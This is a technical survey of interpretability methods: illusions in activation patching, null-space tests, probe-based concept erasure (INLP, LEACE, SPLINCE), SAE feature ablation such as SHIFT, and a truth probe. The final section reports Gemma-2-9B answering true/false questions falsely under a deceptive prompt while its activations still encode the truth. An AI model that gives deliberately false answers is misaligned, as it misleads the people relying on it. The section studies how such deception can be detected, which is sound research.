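Makelov and colleagues show what can go wrong in a network with one input x, a hidden vector (x, 0, x) and the output 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x. The first coordinate encodes x, but its output weight is 0. The second has a nonzero output weight but is dormant, meaning that it is always zero on real inputs. The third also encodes x, and it determines the output on real inputs. The table shows what happens when the input is 1 and the source input is 5.

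| Direction patched | Hidden vector after patching | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching the first or second coordinate alone does not change the output, but patching their mixture works as well as patching the third. The two inputs differ by 4/√2 along the mixture, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The inputs differ in the unread coordinate, and the patch adds half of that difference to the dormant coordinate, which the output weights read.

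Deletion fails in the same way. A probe along (1, 1, 0)/√2 recovers x exactly. Projecting out that direction turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x), and the network then always outputs zero. A null-space test would suggest that the network depends entirely on a direction that its normal computation does not use.

To detect the problem, Makelov and colleagues split v into a part in the null space of the weights and a part in the row space, then patch along the row-space part alone. If the effect disappears, the original patch relied on information that the weights cannot read.

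### Name order in GPT-2 small

They applied this test to indirect object identification. In this task, the model completes a sentence such as "Anna and Tom met for lunch, and Tom handed a book to" with the name that has appeared only once, "Anna". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 small does this. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal to the residual stream that depends on whether the repeated name came first or second. Name mover heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups and contributes almost nothing.

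Makelov and colleagues searched for the name-order signal with distributed alignment search (DAS). This method trains a direction so that patching along it makes the model answer as if the names were in the source prompt's order. They trained one direction in the hidden vector of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, then tested each on new names and sentence templates.

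Their main measure is the percentage fall in the correct name's score lead over the repeated name. At 100 percent, the two names tie on average, and above that the model prefers the repeated one. The last column gives the percentage of cases in which the model predicted the repeated name.

| What the patch replaces | Fall in score difference (%) | Repeated name predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden vector | −8 | 0.0 |
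| MLP direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Its row-space part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Its null-space part | 0 | 0.0 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Its part read by name movers | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Its remaining part | 13.9 | 0.4 |

Replacing the whole MLP vector slightly *increases* the model's preference for the correct name, but replacing one direction inside it removes almost half of that preference. Most of this reduction disappears without the direction's null-space part, although that part has no effect by itself. The two parts of the direction have nearly equal lengths, 0.65 and 0.75. This fits the theory, because replacing a mixture of an unread and a dormant direction, at angle α to the unread one, changes the activation along the dormant one in proportion to cos α · sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees.

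Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction in an MLP with random weights. They patched along it and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. The effect was even stronger than before. The misleading direction therefore depends more on the MLP's position in the network than on anything the MLP learned. The MLP receives the name-order signal from the residual stream, and its nonlinear function largely preserves the separation between the two orders, even within the null space of W_out. A probe on the hidden vector could therefore succeed using only information that W_out discards.

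For the residual stream, the query matrices of three name mover heads stood in for all the components that read from it. These matrices read 192 dimensions, which contain 91 percent of the trained direction's length, compared with about 50 percent for a random direction. Removing the part of the trained direction outside these dimensions hardly weakened the patch. But that part still had an effect of 13.9 percent by itself, so other components do read some of this approximate null space.

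### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that natural activations vary in directions that later weights map to zero, so a faithful direction may also have a null-space part. In the small network, even the third coordinate fails the test. Its row-space part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20 percent of the full effect.

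The same calculation leaves the misleading mixture with 40 percent, so the test ranks the two directions in the wrong order. The result also depends on leaving the row-space part at its shorter length. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales that part to length one, which Wu and colleagues expect to increase the loss. In this network, rescaling removes the loss for both directions because the output weights read only one direction, (0, 2, 1)/√5. Every row-space part becomes the same vector, so the test cannot distinguish between them. W_out in GPT-2 small reads 768 directions, so the test can be informative there.

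Wu and colleagues also object to the measure. If a patch lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the score difference falls by about half but the answer stays the same. They consider a patch that changes 4.2 percent of answers to have found nothing. The warning is fair, but GPT-2 small starts from odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the correct name, and a 46.7 percent fall in the score difference would reduce these to roughly 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components usually share a signal, so one that shifts the odds this much would matter if the shift reflected how the model normally works.

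A similar disagreement concerns facts. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found MLP directions that changed the model's completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "Rome". The effect again depended on the null-space part. Wu and colleagues reply that training a direction on a single pair of facts only optimizes it to return the source's answer.

Whether a direction looks misleading depends on which parts of a network count as units. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the small network's hidden coordinates makes the misleading direction look like the normal route. In a transformer, they argue, this rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, although the two do different jobs. They also concede that the MLP could contain two real signals that cancel out, but they consider it unlikely that this happens in every MLP between two communicating heads. The random-weight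 experiment supports them, since the direction works there without any trained MLP computation.

The two groups agree on where the model stores name order. In Wu and colleagues' own replication, patching the residual stream after layer 8 changed about 70 percent of answers, while patching the MLP changed 4 percent.

### How common are such patches?

Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole vector gives a more general check. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching orthogonal parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. In the small network, the mixture raises the output by 4, (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4, and the third coordinate raises it by 4, for a total change of 4. If one direction in GPT-2's MLP has an effect of 46.7 percent and the whole vector has an effect of −8 percent, the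 rest of the vector must have an effect of about −55 percentage points.

They also found that DAS directions trained with the usual cross-entropy loss had larger effects than patching the whole activation at most sites inside the networks they studied. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the directions to match the network's own effect instead of rewarding larger effects. A larger effect is therefore not better evidence that a direction carries the property. An excess also does not prove that the route is false, since the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 small has a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7 versus 123.6) yet passes the null-space test.

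Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways are silent on every test prompt but can change the answer when a patch pushes later activations outside their normal range. When the task was to choose "he" or "she", DAS found them readily. When the pathways worked through visibly abnormal neurons, they accounted for most of the decision in 81 to 100 percent of the cases where DAS succeeded.

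To look for natural pathways of this kind, Liu and Chen held later neurons within the ranges seen in normal runs and checked whether patches still worked. A change in the null space of the later weights does not affect those neurons, so the check correctly treats it as harmless. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful patches depended on abnormal activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent of successful patches on subject-verb agreement did, but only when Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the genuine direction.

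These figures are reassuring about ordinary patches to the residual stream, but they don't cover patches inside an MLP, where the problem in GPT-2 arose. The check can also miss abnormal combinations of individually normal values. It may also miss a false route that feeds into the usual one, because later neurons may look normal.

### Comparing a probe with the output matrix

Instead of looking for a null space, one can compare what a probe recovers with what the model's own matrix recovers. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, did this to study membership signals, which are traces of whether a particular text was in a model's training data. At each layer ℓ they measured how well three predictors identify the next token of a text. One knows only how common each token is, one is a linear probe, and one applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix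 directly to layer ℓ, a method called the logit lens. With L for the average cross-entropy loss, their scores are

D(ℓ) = L_frequency − L_probe(ℓ)

U(ℓ) = L_frequency − L_lens(ℓ)

G(ℓ) = D(ℓ) − U(ℓ) = L_lens(ℓ) − L_probe(ℓ)

D is decodable information and U is used information. If the loss is 5 for token frequencies, 3 for the probe and 4 for the lens, then D is 5 − 3 = 2, U is 5 − 4 = 1, and the gap G is D − U = 1. A positive gap means that a trained probe recovers more information about the next token than the output matrix would if applied directly to that layer.

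Dai and colleagues then compared how training changed these scores for texts in the training set (members) and similar texts outside it. Ordinary fine-tuning on solutions to mathematics problems increased both D and U more for members. They also tested a technique for exposing membership, reinforcement learning that rewards a model for reconstructing candidate texts. It lowered U overall, but less for members, with a difference of up to 0.18 nats on one set of problems and 0.20 on another. D showed no comparable difference. Dai and colleagues conclude that this training mainly affects how accessible the information is, rather than how much of it the activations contain.

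The gap does not measure unused information, because later layers can also use what the output matrix cannot read. Suppose a layer's activation is (z, 0), the next layer copies z into the second coordinate, and the output matrix reads only that coordinate. At the first of these layers, the probe recovers z and the lens recovers nothing, although the output depends entirely on z. In the models that Dai and colleagues studied, U was below zero in early layers, where later blocks had not yet converted the information into a form suited to the output matrix. Dai and colleagues therefore focus on changes in the gap rather than its size.

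The last layer is the only one read solely by the output matrix, but there the probe may recover less than the output matrix does, because it learns from a small sample and, on one dataset, has limited capacity. Dai and colleagues expect a negative gap at that layer and treat D as a lower bound.

The choice of reader can change the gap's sign. When they replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens, which adds a trained linear translation at each layer, U exceeded D at every layer. They rejected the tuned lens because the translation learns to imitate what later layers do.

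U is also measured without intervening on the model, so it cannot show that the model uses what the lens recovers. To get causal evidence, Dai and colleagues swapped activations between the original model and the one trained by reinforcement learning. On one dataset, the membership effect arose between layers 8 and 20. This suggests that the middle layers changed what they write to the residual stream. The gap cannot distinguish such a change from a change in how the output matrix reads the stream.

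### Coordinates that most matrices ignore

In *Which the Eye Fears*, Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) examined several readers at once to learn why later blocks do not reduce massive activations. These are a handful of coordinates in the residual stream that reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical value and persist through most layers.

For a weight matrix W, they compute the eigenvectors of WᵀW. An eigenvalue is the square of the factor by which W stretches its eigenvector, so an eigenvalue of zero means that W ignores that direction. The approximate null space consists of the directions whose eigenvalues are at most 1 percent of the largest and together make up at most 1 percent of the total. If P projects onto this space and e_k is the unit vector along coordinate k, the coordinate's null occupancy is

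η_k = ‖P e_k‖²

It ranges from 0, when the coordinate lies outside the approximate null space, to 1, when it lies entirely inside.

In four models with up to 2.56 billion parameters, almost all massive coordinates had higher null occupancy than almost all non-massive ones in the value, query and MLP input matrices. Key matrices showed a similar pattern, though it was weaker in the smallest model. The matrices that write to the residual stream did not show this pattern. Blocks therefore keep adding to coordinates that they hardly read, which helps explain why the massive values persist.

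The absolute scores are harder to interpret, so comparisons between coordinates are safer. An orthogonal matrix discards no direction, so the formula gives it a score of 0, but Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report 0.50 for one.

A high null occupancy is also much weaker evidence of non-use than an exact null space. An eigenvalue that is 1 percent of the largest corresponds to a stretching factor that is 10 percent of the largest, so a matrix may still stretch a direction counted as null a tenth as much as the direction it stretches most. If the value along that direction is a thousand times larger than usual, the response can be large. Massive coordinates also dominate the length of the activation, so removing one would change how normalisation scales all the others.

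Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then trained models in which certain matrices could not develop a null space. When they kept the value matrices orthogonal, massive activations still appeared and still had little effect on the outputs of the query and MLP matrices. When they fixed the MLP input matrices instead, the largest activation fell from about 2,270 to 681, and the massive coordinates still had little effect on the outputs of the value, query and key matrices.

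## Classifiers known to rely on a misleading cue

Nobody knows independently whether BERT or LLaMA uses part of speech, so a test's wrong answer about them can go unnoticed. Experimenters can expose such errors by running the test on classifiers they train for the purpose. If every biography in the training data describes a woman, gender can't help a classifier predict profession. If all the nurses are women and all the professors are men, the classifier can tell them apart by gender, and its predictions for male nurses and female professors will show how much it does. A sound test should find no use of gender in the first case and heavy use in the second.

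### Probes that pick up the task's own features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, applied INLP to classifiers that should not use the property in question. They first proved a result about probes under favourable conditions, in which the activation keeps the property's features separate from those the task needs, and the property's features are enough to predict it perfectly. Even then, a probe trained to maximise the margin between the classes, such as a support vector machine, gives weight to the task's features if these also separate the examples closest to its boundary.

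For example, suppose an activation is (t, g), where t is positive for nurses and negative for professors, and g is positive for women and negative for men.

| Person | Activation | Score along (0, 1) | Score along (1, 1)/√2 | After removing (1, 1)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 | (0, 0) |
| Female professor | (−1, 3) | 3 | 1.41 | (−2, 2) |
| Male nurse | (1, −3) | −3 | −1.41 | (2, −2) |
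| Male professor | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1.41 | (0, 0) |

Both directions identify gender perfectly, but the probe learns (1, 1)/√2 because it keeps everyone at least 1.41 from the boundary instead of 1. Removing that direction turns (t, g) into ((t − g)/2, (g − t)/2). A profession classifier that used only t now receives (t − g)/2, so gender affects its output as much as profession does, and it can't classify the female nurse or the male professor. A new probe can still partly predict gender from what remains. Once INLP deletes the direction that probe uses, nothing is left of the representation.

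The general proof likewise starts from a probe that uses only the property's features and tilts it slightly towards the task's features. The tilt moves the boundary away from the closest examples, and a small enough tilt brings no other example too close. In the earlier example of number and spelling, INLP found the right direction first and caused damage in later rounds. Kumar and colleagues show that even the first direction can be wrong.

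They then tested four tasks without these simplifying assumptions. They fine-tuned RoBERTa for the tweets and sentence pairs, and summed pretrained word vectors for the synthetic sentences. They trained each classifier on examples that all had the same value of the property, froze it, and ran INLP on data in which the task and the property were correlated to varying degrees.

| Text | Task | Property to remove | Task accuracy after INLP |
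|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | Does one sentence contradict the other? | Negation words | Chance, unless task and property were uncorrelated |
| Tweets | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | Below 60%, unless uncorrelated |
| Tweets | Is the sentiment positive or negative? | Author's race | Below 60%, unless uncorrelated |
| Synthetic sentences | Is there a number word? | Sentence length | 50% (chance) at every level of correlation |

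A researcher using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude from these drops that the classifiers used the properties. A random-direction control would probably not prevent this mistake, as in the example of number and spelling.

The synthetic result needs a separate explanation, because accuracy fell to chance even without correlation. Each projection with a new direction removes more information from the activations, so INLP destroys all of it if it runs for too long. But stopping early can leave the classifier more dependent on the property INLP was supposed to remove. When the labels agreed on 80 percent of examples, accuracy began to drop at about the seventh projection. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP.

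For real text, where they could not edit the property so easily, Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score. It uses only the examples that break the correlation, such as contradictions without negation words:

ψ = |1 − A/A*|

A is the tested classifier's accuracy on these examples, and A* is the accuracy of a classifier trained without access to the correlation. If A is 60 percent and A* is 80 percent, ψ is 0.25. On the synthetic sentences, the score correlated at 0.83 with the effect of changing the length directly.

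The experiment assumes that a classifier ignores a property that never varied in its training data. This assumption is no more certain here than it was for Ravichander and colleagues' past-tense sentences. But stronger correlation led to faster damage, as the theory predicts, and a hidden dependence on the property would not obviously produce that pattern.

Kumar and colleagues also examined adversarial removal, which trains a network to do the task while preventing a second classifier from predicting the property. On the sentence pairs, the probe's accuracy fell only to about the percentage of examples on which the task and property labels agreed. Even perfect removal would leave the accuracy at that level, because the task's features alone predict the property that well. A probe score above chance therefore doesn't show that removal failed, and forcing the score down to chance would harm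 performance on the task.

### LEACE on the biographies

The collection of biographies labelled by gender and profession, on which the nonlinear erasers were tested, provides a more realistic case. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues took BERT's last-layer activation for the marker at the start of each text and trained a logistic regression to predict the profession. They compared how often the classifier recognises women and men who have the same profession. If it recognises 80 percent of female surgeons and 90 percent of male surgeons, the gap in true-positive rates for surgeons is 10 points. Over all professions, they summarise the gaps as

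gap = √(average over professions of (rate for women − rate for men)²)

They then erased gender with LEACE.

| Activations and classifier | Profession accuracy | Gap in true-positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| LEACE, original classifier | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| LEACE, refitted classifier | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Erasure lowered accuracy by two points and cut the gap by more than half. The correlation between the gap in a profession and the share of women in it fell from 0.867 to 0.392. These changes are good evidence that the original classifier relied on gender or on something closely tied to it. But refitting the classifier to the edited activations reversed about two thirds of the reduction in the gap.

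The rebound is possible because LEACE makes the averages for women and men equal across the whole dataset, while the gap compares women and men *within* a profession. Suppose t is now +1 for nurses and −1 for professors, and g is +1 for women and −1 for men. Suppose also that there are as many nurses as professors, and that 90 percent of the nurses are women and 90 percent of the professors are men. LEACE then turns (t, g) into (t − 0.8g, 0).

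| Group | Share of data | Before LEACE | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 45% | (1, 1) | (0.2, 0) |
| Male nurses | 5% | (1, −1) | (1.8, 0) |
| Female professors | 5% | (−1, 1) | (−1.8, 0) |
| Male professors | 45% | (−1, −1) | (−0.2, 0) |

The average for women is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.8 = 0, and the average for men is also 0, so no linear classifier can predict gender better than guessing. Yet female nurses are now much closer to the boundary than male nurses. With some noise in the activations, a profession classifier would miss a larger share of the female nurses. The formula from He and colleagues implies that such differences remain whenever gender and profession are correlated and profession is still linearly readable.

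With 28 professions, gender can leak through the choice of the highest score too, as it did in Ravfogel and colleagues' chained classifiers. Real differences between the biographies can also cause a gap, for instance if male and female nurses tend to work in different specialties. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but it does show that the improvement from 0.198 to 0.084 depended on keeping the old weights, and that linear erasure does not stop a new classifier from treating men and women differently.

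### Protecting what the task needs

SPLINCE is a variant of LEACE that protects the task. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, introduced it under the name SPLICE. Let C be the covariances between the activations and the property, as before, and B the covariances between the activations and the task's label. SPLINCE uses the projection P that moves the activations least, on average, while meeting two conditions:

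PC = 0 and PB = B

PC = 0 guarantees linear erasure, and PB = B keeps every linear correlation with the task at its original strength.

In the example of nurses and professors, C = (0.8, 1) and B = (1, 0.8), and these determine the edit completely. SPLINCE turns (t, g) into

((t − 0.8g)/0.36) · (1, 0.8)

Female nurses end up at (0.56, 0.44) and male nurses at (5, 4). SPLINCE keeps the same quantity as LEACE, t − 0.8g, so it recovers no information about profession. It scales this quantity up so that its covariance with profession returns to 1, from 0.36 after LEACE.

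Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that if two projections delete the same directions, a linear classifier refitted without regularisation makes the same predictions after either one. In their experiment with the biographies, they therefore penalised large weights, which discourages the classifier from using a weak signal. They fine-tuned BERT to distinguish professors from other people, strengthened the correlation between being a professor and being male in the training data, and tested on data without the correlation. As the training correlation grew, SPLINCE increasingly outperformed LEACE and SAL, both in overall accuracy and in accuracy on the worst-classified combination of gender and profession.

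Protection should matter more when later weights stay frozen, as in a test of use. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models openings such as "the plumber wanted that" and measured the odds of "he" against "she" as the next word. Each profession had a stereotype score (high for "plumber") and a factual score (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). They erased the stereotype from the last layer and protected the factual score. The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" change when either score rises by one unit, so 1 means no influence.

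| Model and edit | Stereotype | Factual gender |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, unedited | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| with SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 |
| with LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| with SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| with SAL | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| with LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| with SPLINCE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three edits remove the stereotype's influence and slightly reverse it. SPLINCE leaves the factual information with the most influence, but in Llama 2 it raises that influence well above its original level. This increase is a side effect in a test of use, where the edit should change only the stereotype, though it may be welcome in a product that should avoid stereotypes. Holstege and colleagues also acknowledge that SPLINCE can strongly distort activations and sometimes fails in middle layers.

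A comparison by Pont and Garth suggests that the choice of linear eraser can matter little. On a biography task with BERT activations reduced to 128 dimensions, erasure lowered accuracy for the worst-served group from 78.8 percent to 59.5 percent with either INLP or LEACE, and to 59.0 percent with SPLINCE. Holstege and colleagues' theorem predicts such near-identical scores for a refitted classifier. Pont and Garth then trained a transformation to reduce the interference between gender and profession before erasing gender. With this transformation, accuracy for the worst-served group was 81.6 percent after LEACE. The transformation helps make a classifier fairer, but it replaces the representation that the original classifier used, so it can't show what that classifier relied on.

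### SHIFT: a person chooses what to remove

Marks and colleagues used the biographies to test a sparse-dictionary method, SHIFT (sparse human-interpretable feature trimming). They trained a classifier on male professors and female nurses only, so that gender predicted the label perfectly. The classifier was a logistic regression on Pythia-70M's activations near the end of the network, averaged over all the words of a biography. Pythia itself stayed frozen. SHIFT then has four steps:

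1. **Find the features behind the decision.** Marks and colleagues had SAEs for the word vectors and for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of each layer. For every feature they estimated how much setting it to zero would raise the classifier's loss m. The simplest estimate is −f_i · ∂m/∂f_i, the feature's activity times the slope of the loss. They used a more accurate version that averages the slope over ten points between the feature's actual value and zero. This left 67 features with a large effect.
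2. **Judge them.** A person looked at the texts that activate each feature most and at the words whose probability changes most when the feature is ablated. One feature was active on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted "husband" and "née". Another was active on "RN" and "nurse". Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67, including the one for female-related words, to be irrelevant to profession.
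3. **Ablate the irrelevant features** and run the model and classifier again.
4. **Optionally, retrain the classifier** on the same biased data, with the features still ablated.

The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The "gender" column gives the percentage of answers that name the profession paired with the person's gender in the training data, so a classifier that ignores gender should score 50.

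| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Keyword classifier | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

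The keyword classifier's only inputs are a biography's similarity to each of 20 words, such as "hospital" and "tenure". The two rows with gender labels show the results of using the balanced data to pick the neurons or features most responsible for gender. SHIFT, which used no gender labels, matched the label-based choice of features on profession and beat it on the worst group. Marks and colleagues gave up on a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they could interpret essentially none of the neurons.

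The profession and gender columns depend on each other. An answer matches both labels or neither on the half of the test set made up of male professors and female nurses, and exactly one label on the other half. The two percentages therefore add up to 50 plus the accuracy on male professors and female nurses. For the original classifier, this accuracy is 61.9 + 87.4 − 50 = 99.3 percent, which leaves only 24.5 percent for female professors and male nurses. These two accuracies are 92.5 and 84.5 percent after SHIFT, and 95.1 and 91.1 percent after retraining, so most of the reliance on gender has gone, though not quite all.

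Retraining brought the classifier closer to one trained on balanced data, even though gender still predicted every label in the training data and the classifier could have learned to rely on it again. The ablations must therefore have made gender harder to exploit than profession. Marks and colleagues did not report how well a new probe could predict gender from the edited activations, so the experiment doesn't show how completely the ablations removed it.

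### An easy cue

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a profession classifier may rely on gender through simple words like "she" and "he". In the post's experiments, ablating only the features outside the word-vector dictionary lowers overall accuracy to 84 percent and worst-group accuracy to 58.5 percent. A new classifier, trained on layer 1 after pronouns and gendered titles were deleted from the biographies, reached 93.7 percent overall and 89.2 percent for the worst group. This is about the same as SHIFT with retraining, but the new classifier used no dictionary.

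The same post concludes that the task is too simple to validate SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method. SHIFT's features for gendered words do drive the classifier's decisions, so it gave a correct answer here as a test of use. But a person could have found those words by reading the biographies, so the result is little evidence of how well SHIFT would work on cues that no single word reveals.

### Two automated versions

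Human judgement is slow to collect and hard to reproduce. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into two automatic tests for comparing dictionaries.

The first, spurious correlation removal (SCR), again trains a classifier on data in which two labels coincide. It scores each feature by

I_i = (d_i · w)(average f_i in one class − average f_i in the other)

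where w is the classifier's weight vector. Ablating a feature lowers the classifier's score by f_i(d_i · w), so I_i is the feature's contribution to the average difference in score between the classes. The test takes the features with the largest contributions and ablates those that a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judges unrelated to the intended label. A faster variant skips this judge and picks the features that contribute most to a separate probe for the misleading label. The result is

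S_SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased)/(A_oracle − A_biased)

with all three accuracies measured on balanced data, and the oracle trained directly on the intended label. By this formula, the original SHIFT experiment without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

The table gives the best accuracies, in percent, that Karvonen and colleagues obtained with any of their dictionaries.

| Model and professions | Intended label | Accuracy on it, before → after | Accuracy on the misleading label, before → after |
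|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor or nurse | Profession | 72 → 91 | 77 → 52 |
| Pythia-70M, architect or journalist | Profession | 63 → 88 | 86 → 53 |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor or nurse | Gender | 64 → 83 | 86 → 65 |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect or journalist | Gender | 69 → 94 | 80 → 55 |

Gemma's classifiers relied mainly on profession, so the test treats profession as the misleading cue and removes it. Training also affected how much a classifier relied on each label. With large batches, Gemma's classifier hardly picked up gender, so Karvonen and colleagues reduced the batch size to get one that used both. Experimenters therefore have to test a classifier on balanced data to find out which cues it uses, even when they designed the training set to teach it a particular one.

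In the original professor-and-nurse setting, a single SAE at layer 4 that keeps only the k largest features brought Pythia's classifier to 90 percent. With the older type of SAE, the classifier reached 88 percent using dictionaries throughout the network and 86 percent using only the word-vector dictionary. The small difference between these last two results supports the post's point that the cue is mostly in individual words.

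The second test, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), needs no misleading correlation. It takes texts from several classes, such as professions, and trains one probe per class. It then ablates the features that contribute most to class i and measures how much the accuracy of each probe j changes. With Δ_ij for the size of that change, the score is

S_TPP = max_i Δ_ii − max_{i≠j} Δ_ij

Suppose that ablating the features for nurses lowers the nurse probe's accuracy by 25 points, the largest such drop for any class, and that the largest drop any ablation causes in another class's probe is 2 points. The score is then 23 points. A high score requires an edit that affects its target and spares closely related properties. This checks selectivity more broadly than Canby and colleagues do, since they test only one other property. One drawback of taking the maximum is that the Δ_ii term reflects only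 the class that was easiest to disrupt.

Newer types of SAE scored higher than the older type on both tests. Scores with and without the language model's judgements were closely correlated (0.81 for SCR and 0.88 for TPP), but without those judgements even a randomly initialised SAE scored relatively well on TPP. The model's judgements matched human labels only moderately, with a chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's κ) of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession.

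Both tests measure what a small added classifier reads from the activations, not what the language model uses to write text. Shan and Mueller (2025) come closer to testing the model's own behaviour in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*. By ablating SAE features in Gemma-2-9B, they reduced its race and gender stereotypes about professions while preserving its ability to recognise the demographics that names suggest. Choosing features by their estimated effect on the output worked well for these stereotypes, but choosing them by correlation worked better for bias about education, so neither selection method is reliably best.

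### What a fair comparison would need

The figures for LEACE and SHIFT come from the same collection of biographies but answer different questions.

| | LEACE experiment | SHIFT experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT | Pythia-70M |
| Professions | 28 | 2 |
| Gender and profession in the training data | Correlated | Identical |
| Information beyond profession labels | A gender label for each biography | A person's judgement of 67 features |
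| Place of the edit | Last layer | Many places in the network |
| Measure | Gap in true-positive rates | Accuracy on balanced data |

A gap of 0.084 and a worst-group accuracy of 76 percent do not show that either method is better. One also could not simply run LEACE on SHIFT's training data, where gender and profession are the same label, because linearly erasing one also erases the other. SPLINCE has no solution on this data, because its conditions would require PC = 0 and PC = C at once. Marks and colleagues note more generally that almost all earlier methods need labelled data in which the cue and the task label sometimes differ.

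With balanced data, the two families could agree. In the example of nurses and professors, an SAE with separate features for t and g would let a person ablate g and leave (t, 0). LEACE leaves (t − 0.8g, 0) when fitted to biased data, but it also leaves (t, 0) when fitted to equal numbers of all four groups, because t and g are then uncorrelated. The information that breaks the correlation comes from balanced labels in LEACE and from a person's reading of the features in SHIFT.

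Like the selective edit in the spelling example, (t, 0) leaves gender decodable with 90 percent accuracy on the biased data, but a classifier that uses only t now treats men and women in the same profession identically.

A direct comparison would test LEACE against ablating SAE features on the same model and biased classifier, using the same balanced labels to fit LEACE and to choose the features. Karvonen and colleagues did not compare their dictionaries with LEACE because they aimed to evaluate SAEs, not to improve on concept erasure. Pont and Garth compared seven erasure methods on the biographies, none of which used an SAE.

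The comparison should also include the test that INLP failed. Ablating SHIFT's 55 features from the classifier trained on balanced data should barely change its answers, because they match gender only 49.4 percent of the time. Marks and colleagues do not report this test, so their experiment shows that SHIFT can detect and remove a cue that a classifier uses, but not that it would give a negative result for a classifier that doesn't use the cue.

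## A truth probe split into sparse features

In the SHIFT experiments, sparse features explained the decisions of a small classifier that researchers had trained and attached to a language model. Tiwari and colleagues ran a similar test on a language model's own answers. They took a linear probe for truth, ranked SAE features by their alignment with it, and ablated different sets of them to see which changed the answers.

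### Truth in a model instructed to lie

The task comes from *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025). The model reads a statement such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and must answer "True" or "False". The prompt either instructs the model to be honest, instructs it to be deceptive and assess the statement incorrectly, or does neither. Under the honest prompt, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model tuned to follow instructions, answered 97.9 percent of affirmative statements and 95.4 percent of negated ones correctly. Under the deceptive prompt, these figures fell to 15.9 and 44.4 percent, so the model did not always follow the instruction to lie.

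Tiwari and colleagues used only the deceptive prompt, with statements on six topics and their negations. They recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt after layer 20, near the middle of the network. Their probe, called TTPD (training of truth and polarity direction), describes the activation for statement j in dataset i as

ĥ_ij = μ_i + τ_ij t_G + τ_ij p_i t_P

Here μ_i is the dataset's average activation, τ_ij is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p_i is +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated statements. The direction t_G separates true from false in both kinds of statement, while t_P captures a difference that reverses under negation. The probe scores an activation by its coordinate along t_G. It reached an AUROC of 0.98, so a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one 98 percent of the time. The model therefore encodes truth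 strongly even when instructed to deny it.

A logistic regression also classified the statements almost perfectly, but Tiwari and colleagues rejected it because its most heavily weighted features depended on the regularisation, the penalty on large weights. Training accuracy stayed between 98 and 100 percent at every setting, but only 7 percent of the features in either the top 30 without a penalty or the top 30 with the strongest penalty appeared in both lists.

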